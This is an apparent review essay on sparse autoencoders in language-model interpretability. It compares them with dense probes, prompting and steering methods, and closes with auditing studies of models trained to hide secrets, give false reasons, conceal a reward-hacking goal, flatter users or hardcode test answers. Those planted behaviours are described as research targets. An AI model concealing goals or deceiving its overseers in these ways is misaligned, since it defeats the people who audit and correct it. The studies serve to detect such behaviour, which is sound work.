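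Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why they didn't find the same advantage. One is that Bricken and colleagues studied a single topic, which may be among the few where SAEs do better. The other is that the pooled baseline in Bricken and colleagues' study took the highest value of each raw dimension, which works poorly. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might improve both methods.

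The two groups also got different results on changed inputs. When Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them as strings of characters, the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90, the opposite of what happened with living rooms in French. This SAE was trained on extra biology text, which may have given it latents for the topic that work in many formats. A specialised SAE could therefore be worthwhile for a company that cares about one kind of harm, although nobody has compared it with an attention-pooled probe on the same data.

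Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a larger advantage on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety training. They summed each latent's activity over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regression on every latent instead of a selected few. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that were correct. In toxicity detection across five languages, their method scored 0.85 to 0.90 and dense probes scored 0.80 to 0.85, but the dense probes read only the last token.

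Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to 0 and 1 in their pooled experiment and found that it made SAE probes worse. This was only a partial replication, because they max-pooled 128 latents, while Gallifant and colleagues summed all the latents. The full method might still do well against an attention-pooled baseline.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested a much larger SAE, with about 512,000 latents, on GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat dense probes on the last token. Film reviews were the exception when labels were scarce, probably because the model had already collected the sentiment at the last token and the other tokens mostly added noise.

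Tillman and Mossing also improved the dense probe by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probing the last token. With plenty of labels, this roughly matched the max-pooled SAE probe, and with few labels it usually did better. They think the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, while max-pooling gathers it outside the model. If that's right, much of the SAE probe's lead came from reading more of the text. But their comparison includes no attention-pooled probe, which would have tested this more directly.

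| Study | What the SAE probe reads | Main dense rival | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Highest value over all tokens | Last token, or highest value of each dimension | SAE slightly on synthetic prompts, dense on human ones |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Sum over all tokens | Last token | SAE on most tasks |
| Tillman and Mossing | Highest value over all tokens | Last token | SAE on most tasks |
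| Kantamneni and colleagues, main tests | Last token | Last token | Dense |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled test | Highest value over all tokens | Learned weighting of all tokens | Dense |

The SAE probes did well when they could use the whole text and the dense probe couldn't, or could only crudely. Pooling is unlikely to explain all of the variation in results, since the studies also differ in their models, tasks and ways of selecting latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that, because of these differences, the positive and negative results needn't contradict each other. They recommend a study that keeps the model, layer, data split and tuning budget fixed while varying the pooling and the selection of latents.

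### Errors that the latents exposed

SAEs looked more useful when Kantamneni and colleagues examined the datasets themselves rather than scores. On CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, latent 369585 in the largest SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Some of the sentences it flagged were labelled "grammatical" but were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

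They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the correct answer. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. The single latent, a k = 128 probe and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did best and logistic regression worst.

A classifier that perfectly copied CoLA's labels would score zero on the mislabelled sentences, so that subset favours classifiers that disagree with the labels. Since the latent was no more accurate overall, it must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the other 75%. The language models also made mistakes, such as marking "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, although the construction is ordinary, if old-fashioned. Native speakers who checked CoLA's labels disagreed with 13% of them, so the 25% estimate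 of mislabelled sentences is probably too high.

In another dataset, the task was to tell human writing from text written by ChatGPT. One latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. A last-token probe could use this difference without learning anything about style.

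The same investigation raises doubts about some other tasks. A latent that seems to track text length had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three tasks that were supposed to be about news topics. The pooled experiment included two of these tasks, and almost every method had a perfect score on both. If text length explains these scores, the tasks don't test whether a method can detect a topic.

Logistic regression could reveal both the grammar errors and the full stops. For CoLA, Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the sentences whose labels the probe rated least likely. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the probe over about 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they discovered both problems through SAE latents and only later confirmed that logistic regression would have worked. They also accept that a single probe reveals only its strongest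 cue, while an SAE can separate several.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their synthetic prompts. One feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, and their classifier had learned to treat it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the dense one rated nearly all of them harmless. They also looked for weaknesses using the raw dimensions with the largest weights. This led them to phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. SAE features can therefore reveal a flaw that individual raw dimensions miss. Bricken and colleagues didn't report running the whole dense probe over a large body of text, so their result doesn't show that SAE features beat that method.

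### The missing test at other layers

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the baselines at several layers and report the results in the appendices. They used these results to choose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and, for a replication, layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the baselines did only slightly better than at the next-best layer. They ran the SAE probes only at the chosen layers.

The Llama results were broadly the same. SAE probes weren't significantly better than baselines when data was plentiful, although they did unusually well on a few datasets, and they didn't help when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were noisy. This replication used a single SAE with an L0 of 55, even though the Gemma results favoured a higher L0. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't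 statistically significant.

The three runs use different models, but each tests a layer about halfway through (layer 20 of 42, layer 16 of 32 and layer 12 of 26). They therefore can't show whether SAE probes do better on some tasks near the start or end of a model.

Gallifant and colleagues tested SAE probes at early, middle and late layers, including layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The middle layers usually had slightly higher scores, so layer 20 was probably a reasonable choice for the SAE probes too, at least on average. But Till's objection was about individual tasks, so an average over tasks can't settle it. Gallifant and colleagues also compared all the SAE scores with one averaged dense score, so their results don't show how the gap between the two methods changes with depth.

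Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of the study. The closest is *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which tests a new SAE design at layers 12 and 20 on the same 113 datasets. The new design beats older SAEs only marginally at these layers, and this comparison doesn't include dense probes. Other work has adopted the original choice of layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because the baselines of Kantamneni and colleagues had done best there. They list the single layer as a limitation and plan to test others.

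Results on synthetic data give some reason to doubt that a better layer would close the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduced the synthetic model that Chanin later used, reports an F1 of 0.974 for dense probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The SAEs scored lower because they hadn't learned the features well enough. A bad layer or an unsuitable human concept can't explain the difference, because the model has no layers to choose between and the probes had to detect its true features. However, the dense probes had two million labelled activations, so this result is weak evidence about the scarce-data condition, where a compact representation should help most.

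The rerun that Till asked for would take fairly little compute. Google had already released the SAEs that Gallifant and colleagues used for layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, so a researcher could repeat the quiver test at all three layers without training new SAEs.

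## Steering and discovery: tasks that suit different methods

The probing study tested only whether a method can detect a concept. A method can detect concepts very well and still steer poorly, even with the same model, layer and concepts.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, finetuning, SAEs and several kinds of supervised vector on both tasks. They tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts at each layer. The concepts came from the SAEs' labels, short descriptions that a language model had written for each latent. For every concept, a language model wrote some texts that contain it and some that don't, and the supervised methods learned from these.

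To score detection, Wu and colleagues computed each method's AUC on new texts. To score steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction, such as a request for travel advice, and checked whether it could work in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

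score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The maximum score is 2, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" twenty times gets 0. A fluent response that includes the concept but only half follows the instruction gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

The table gives the detection scores averaged over all four layers and the steering scores for Gemma-2-9B.

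| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent with the best AUC | 0.92 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It is about as good as any other method at detection, but its steering scores are less than a third of prompting's. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector to do both tasks.

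The two SAE rows show the same split between detection and steering. Choosing the latent by its AUC rather than its label raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering. The latent that best detects a concept is apparently often poor at producing it.

Taking the concepts from the SAEs' labels helps the SAEs, because every concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. But if a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the latent on a concept it doesn't represent. The jump in detection suggests that wrong labels were common, since another latent often fitted the label much better. Wu and colleagues mention label quality as a caveat.

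### Choosing latents by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish input latents, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output latents, which make particular words more likely. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2 activates on the word "primary". Turning it up a little has no effect, but turning it up a lot makes the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Turning up a latent for hair at layer 22 produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

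To find output latents, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a latent's decoder direction, which gives the 20 words it should promote. They then turn the latent up strongly while the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

output score = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the rank of the most likely of those 20 words, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Very few latents scored highly as both input and output latents. In the first half of the model most were input latents, in the last third most were output latents, and in between both scores were low.

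That pattern matters for AxBench because layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, is in the first half, where few latents have much effect on the output. Filtering by output score helped more at layer 20 than at layer 31, as we would expect.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
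| LoRA finetuning, from Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the score from Wu and colleagues. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement was present before they applied the filter. The filter multiplied their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It closed about a third of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and an eighth at layer 31.

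Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they drew different instructions or because the language model that rates responses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their case, is unstable. The order of averaging may also have contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test instructions, then take the harmonic mean.

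Suppose one fluent response contains the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings of 2, 0 and 2), and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept (0, 2 and 2). AxBench scores each response before averaging, so both get zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, even though each response failed on one criterion. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so comparing these SAE results with baseline scores copied from AxBench is risky.

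The filter also removes every concept whose latent scores too low, so the method's average covers only the remaining concepts, while the baselines' averages cover all concepts. In a sample of latents from every layer, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The method can't help someone steer towards a removed concept, and its average doesn't reflect this. A fair comparison would recompute the baselines' averages on the remaining concepts.

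Which method scores higher also depends on the layer. At layer 31, the filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401, and Arad and colleagues report it as the best of the methods that edit activations. At layer 20, ReFT-r1 wins by 0.630 to 0.546. Both methods score higher at layer 20, so ReFT-r1 would win if each method used the better of these two layers.

### Better labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag in each forum.

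Steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA's AxBench result on several forums. The method worked at layer 17 of Gemma-2-9B as well as at layer 32, where Jørgensen and Hansen had done all their tuning, which is good evidence that it isn't tied to one layer. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Latents their method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the improvement doesn't come only from clearer labels.

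Prompting still scored highest, and it scored higher than in AxBench, possibly because "baseball" is an easier request than a typical machine-written label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with LoRA's score on the old concepts. They also kept only the topics that some latent matched well. So they have shown that an SAE can steer towards concepts it represents clearly, but not whether it would match LoRA on those concepts.

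Jørgensen and Hansen think it is somewhat unfair to compare steering with prompting, since the model was trained to follow instructions. For a practical user, that training is simply a reason to prompt. They largely accept this, and call steering with latents a form of "*controlled* damage" that is more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product.

Other work also finds that the details of selection matter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reported that more interpretable latents tend to steer somewhat better, most clearly in very sparse SAEs, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour aren't the best for steering. Latents that point in a similar direction to a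 probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that an SAE often splits one concept across several latents. AxBench and Arad and colleagues steer with one latent at a time, so they would miss part of such a concept.

Tuning effort can matter just as much. The 2024 workshop paper *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* revisited a narrow test in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. It reports that SAEs matched supervised features on this test, and notes that the SAEs in earlier evaluations hadn't been tuned for best performance.

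### A coding task that SAEs won

SAEs have also outperformed other methods on a problem from a company that wanted a language model to write fuzz tests without regular expressions (regexes, a compact notation for text patterns). Fuzz tests feed unusual inputs to a program to find bugs. The company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, but neither worked well enough.

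In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. Training took about nine hours on an A100 chip. They used the latents both to detect when the model was writing a regex and to steer it away from doing so. They reported that this beat the baselines, including directions learned from labelled examples.

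In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks gave two reasons for the win: good data isolating the behaviour was hard to get, and the latents allowed finer steering with fewer side effects. The first reason surprised him, because collecting examples of regexes seemed more "tricky and annoying" than fundamentally difficult. He guessed, with low confidence, that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could have trained a good enough probe.

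The study also seems not to have tried one strong baseline. A reader proposed checking the code for regexes every hundred tokens or so and, on finding one, going back and inserting a comment that tells the model not to use them. One of the researchers thought this reasonable, but replied that generating the code again is expensive and that placing the comment well is difficult. These are legitimate reasons to prefer the SAE, but they don't show that it produces better output.

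Regexes may also be an unusually easy concept for an SAE. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that the few clear successes of SAEs involved fairly simple concepts, such as "is a regex", and thought most of those successes came from niche or contrived settings.

### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues' own task, from March 2025, used probes to classify whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, and labelled data for it was easy to get. They chose it because people outside interpretability care about it, and because they expected a few meaningful latents to generalise to new kinds of prompt better than a dense probe, which can rely on accidental cues.

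The training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. The shifted test set used other sources, including a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The shifted set used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted set 3,850.

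At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, where probing worked most reliably, the dense probe was almost perfect even on the shifted set. The best single latent did noticeably worse. With five or more latents, a sparse probe was nearly perfect on prompts like the training ones, but contrary to the team's prediction, its performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the shifted set.

They made two reasonable attempts to help the SAEs. The original SAEs had not been trained on chat responses written by the model, so the team trained them further on such responses, which improved the probes but did not close the gap. They also tried max-pooling, which helped only slightly. They think the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn. Reading more tokens therefore gave the SAE little advantage, unlike in the studies where it probably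 explained much of the SAE's lead.

The dense probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have matched it. The team had said that coming close while being meaningfully different would count in the SAE's favour. By that standard the result is not simply a loss for SAEs, because the gap was small with five or more latents. But a company that wants to flag harmful prompts would still have no reason to train an SAE.

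Marks objected to treating the result as a test of SAEs. Like Till, he thought that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the arguments for expecting that were weak. He thought it would be fairer to let a person look at the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use.

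A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, this counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. A commenter on the post suggested using SAEs to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse, which would test both how well they describe the model and how useful they are. The correct answer would then depend on the model's own concepts, so it wouldn't matter if its idea of harm differed slightly from the benchmark's.

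### When the concept is the answer

Most of these results fit the rule from Peng and colleagues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to acting on known ones. In discovery, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline. She may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It turns each headline into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, and trains an SAE on these vectors. A statistical model then picks the latents that best predict clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines on which a latent is active with ones on which it isn't, and describes the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". That description is a hypothesis, which the researcher can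 test by having a language model label the headlines directly.

This last step is the best argument for treating discovery separately, because it makes an unreliable latent much less harmful. Suppose a fifth of all headlines express surprise, and surprise raises the click rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a latent is active on half of the surprising headlines and no others. It is a poor detector because it misses the other half. But the click rate will still be 8.9 points higher for headlines on which it is active than for the rest, because only 11% of the rest express surprise. The researcher will notice the latent, and once she has named the concept, she can measure the full 10-point effect without using the SAE.

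On synthetic data, where the correct hypotheses were known, HypotheSAEs had an F1 at least 0.06 higher at finding them than the baselines, which included topic models, short word sequences and prompting a language model for hypotheses. On real data, including headlines and speeches in the US Congress, it found about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters considered them more helpful. A version that skipped the SAE and selected dimensions of the raw embeddings also did worse, which is evidence that the results depend on the SAE as well as on the language model that writes the descriptions.

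Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to compare the responses of different language models. They found, for example, that Grok 4 asked users for more context far more often than GPT-5 did, a difference of about 46 points. They also had language models look for differences in the same data, and reported that the SAE found larger ones at between an eighth and a half of the cost. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a post about the project, describes latents as tags on each text. Because there are so many tags, researchers can check many possible differences, including ones they wouldn't have thought of.

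Peng and colleagues list other discoveries. One group used an SAE to find that a larger OLMo2 model was better at archaic spellings than a smaller one. Another examined human preference data for training chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

### Were the discovery tasks chosen to suit SAEs?

To some extent, the tasks clearly were chosen to suit the method. Movva, Peng and colleagues designed HypotheSAEs for this task, and Movva and Peng are also first authors on the position paper that uses it as evidence. That doesn't make the results wrong, and choosing a task that suits a method is sensible if people need the task done. But the baselines deserve a close look, because researchers usually put more work into their own method than into its rivals.

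The position paper's other main example doesn't compare SAEs with another method. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model had finished the first line, which ended in "grab it", and the second line later ended in "rabbit". This suggests that the model planned its rhyme, and experiments that changed the activations supported the idea. The finding is interesting, but without a comparison it can't show that SAEs are better than other methods at producing such findings.

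Both studies of text data used a language model as a baseline, but it is hard to judge how strong those baselines were. HypotheSAEs used 10 to 100 times less compute than recent methods based on language models, and this advantage should last longest on collections of millions of texts. But language models have improved a lot since early 2025, and one that can read thousands of headlines at once might now propose better hypotheses than the baselines Movva and colleagues used. Another participant in the exchange with Marks also thought it was unclear whether SAEs beat alternatives that need no access to a model's activations.

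Using sparse probes, the DeepMind team quickly discovered that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the main comparison, which also helped the dense probes, since they might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. The team thought they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and cited Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found simple baselines about as good at exposing flawed data.

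The rule has become less strict. Its first version was titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still cites it that way. The current title drops the second half, and the text now mentions increasingly positive results on known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues. The regex study would be another exception, since the company knew which concept it wanted to remove. Marks's explanation fits that case better than the rule does. He thinks interpretability is mostly valuable when it is hard to collect data that isolates the thing one cares about, whether or not anyone has already named it.

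A hypothesis that predicts clicks can also be misleading because of confounding. If a website puts most of its animal stories at the top of the page, a latent for animals will predict clicks even if readers don't care about animals. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that researchers can account for such factors when they select latents.

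The success of HypotheSAEs is also only weak evidence about the SAEs in the probing study. Its SAE works on one embedding for each text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a token position. The latents only have to divide headlines in a way that a person finds informative, and they can do this without matching the concepts that a chatbot uses at layer 20.

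## Tests on models with planted behaviours

It is hard to score how well an interpretability tool helps people discover things about a model, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden rule, goal or secret. They then give an investigator the tool and check whether it helps the investigator find what they planted. The investigator is often another language model, partly because a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the test on the same model.

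Planting a behaviour avoids two problems with earlier comparisons. AxBench took its concepts from the SAEs' own labels, and the probing study used human-chosen concepts that the model might not use. With a planted behaviour, the experimenter picks the target without consulting any interpretability method and can check that the model shows it. But she still has to choose what to plant, how to train the model to show it, who investigates, and what the investigator may do without the tool. The last choice can decide the result, because no tool will seem to help if the investigator can ask the model about its secret and get a truthful answer.

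### Hidden decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem by controlling how much the investigator can learn from the model's own words. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions about cases described by ten fields. In one scenario, the case is a car for sale, with fields such as brand, condition, year and price, and the question is whether to buy it. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and spotting policy violations.

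Each copy follows its own random decision tree, which uses between one and four of the ten fields. The simplest tree might be "buy the car if it is used". A larger one might check the condition first, then apply different price limits to new and used cars. A third of the copies learned only the answers. Another third also learned to follow each answer with the true reason. The rest learned to give a false reason, based on a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

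The investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 looks at ten random cases with the copy's answers and writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. In each test, GPT-5.1 gets at most one extra source of information about the same ten cases. One such source is the gradient, which shows how much a tiny change to each token would shift the answer:

importance of token t = ‖∂(yes − no) / ∂eₜ‖

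Here yes and no are the model's scores for the two answers, and eₜ is the vector for token t as it enters the first layer. A field's score is the sum of its tokens' importance. RelP (relevance patching) scores fields the same way but with a modified gradient calculation. Circuit tracing instead gives GPT-5.1 a map of how SAE-like latents influence one another as the model computes its answer.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three scenarios and all tree sizes. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 percentage points either way.

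| What GPT-5.1 gets besides the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| *Tree vote (no language model or tool)* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

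When the copies gave true reasons, reading those reasons worked best. In the other two conditions, the gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and no other tool reliably helped. The researchers tried five ways of choosing the SAE latents on two of the scenarios, and the choice barely mattered. With copies that gave no reasons, accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 74.5%, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.1 without a tool.

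One case, involving a used BMW, suggests why. The copy had learned to buy any used car. RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition, but in one SAE variant, latents for car models and the BMW brand scored far higher than those for condition. A latent for BMWs is active because the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

GPT-5.1 received SAE latents from all 26 layers, so a bad choice of layer can't explain the result, but the way the information was presented might explain some of it. For the gradient methods, GPT-5.1 got an average score for each field and was told that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. For the SAE, it got about 20 latents per layer for every case and had to work out which fields the latents related to.

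Zhong and colleagues therefore also measured, without GPT-5.1, how much of the variation in each tool's field scores depended on whether the field was in the rule. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for the gradient, and about 2% or less for the logit lens and the SAE variants they tested. This is good evidence that the SAE output contained little about the rule, but it isn't conclusive. They scored a field by looking for latents whose written descriptions mention it, so a poor description would hide a relevant latent.

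The tree vote, in the last row of the table, generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that don't fit the ten examples, and lets the rest vote on each new case. It averages 77.3% over the three conditions, compared with 74.3% for GPT-5.1 without a tool and 77.1% for GPT-5.1 with the gradient. GPT-5.1 evidently didn't make full use of the examples, and the gradient may have helped partly by making up for that. The tree vote does have an advantage, because it relies on the rule being a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. RelP still beats it in all three conditions, though only by 0.2 points when the reasons are false.

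This also limits what follows from a theorem in the paper. Let I be the information that a tool's output gives about the answer to a new case, beyond what the investigator already has from the examples and any stated reasons. For an ideal investigator,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

For an ideal investigator, a tool that adds no information gives no gain in accuracy, and one that adds only 0.01 nats gives a gain of at most 7 points. But an investigator who isn't ideal can gain from a tool that only repeats what the examples already imply, or lose accuracy because the tool's output is long and confusing.

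With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over using no tool grew to about 10 points in the conditions without true reasons. So the same tool can look marginal or quite valuable, depending on how much the investigator can learn without it.

### Secrets that a good prompt can extract

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted secrets instead of rules. One of their models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't decode them for the user. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it.

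A small language model then reads one exchange with the secret-keeper and guesses the secret, with or without the output of a tool. The table covers exchanges in which the user demanded the secret outright. The numbers are percentages of correct guesses, except in the column for hidden instructions, which gives the similarity score of the best of five guesses. Gender has two possible answers, so random guessing gives 50%.

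| Extra information | Secret word | Hidden instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| SAE latents, as written descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE latents, as lists of similar tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

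The last two methods don't need access to activations. Prefilling an answer means writing its opening words, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message can work because the model was trained to withhold the secret in the assistant's messages.

The SAE did much better here than in *Pando*, at least on gender. But its score depended heavily on how the researchers presented the latents to the investigator. Written descriptions were far better for gender, and lists of tokens were better for the hidden instruction. Depending on the format, a study that used only one could have found the SAE mediocre or the best of the tools that read activations.

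The text the tools were applied to mattered just as much. When the user asked for a hint instead of the word itself, the logit lens raised success on the secret word from 42% to 84%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct demand without working out the secret, so the activations may not contain it.

Tuning the opening of the prefilled answer helped a lot for the gender model. The researchers tried ten openings on validation data, and success ranged from 45% to 88%, with an average of 59%. Someone who had tried only one typical opening would probably have concluded that the SAE was much better. The choice of opening mattered little for the hidden instruction, where all ten scored between 98 and 100.

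The secrets in these models were also fairly easy to uncover. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable language model could find them in a longer conversation. Tools that read activations were "unrealistically effective" on their first version of the secret-word model, because its training data contained too little unrelated chat.

### Investigators that can ask their own questions

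In a 2025 auditing game that allowed longer conversations, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*) gave a model a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means seeking a high training score instead of doing what the score was meant to reward, and trained it to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. This shows that an audit can work, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that knew the answer could not have repeated the audit with a different tool.

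Language-model agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected results. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

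The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and can always chat freely with the model. After generating 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent does 16 runs with each set of tools on each of the 56 versions.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it prefill answers, have the model write the user's messages, or have the model continue plain text made no difference when the agent had to come up with its own inputs. But when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the method. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

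The comparison was not quite even, because the agent could request new batches of inputs and hint at what they should cover, while the SAE tool always returned latents from the same 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that occurs only in certain situations might not show up on any of those prompts. So the result applies to this particular SAE tool, and one that let the agent choose the prompts might do better.

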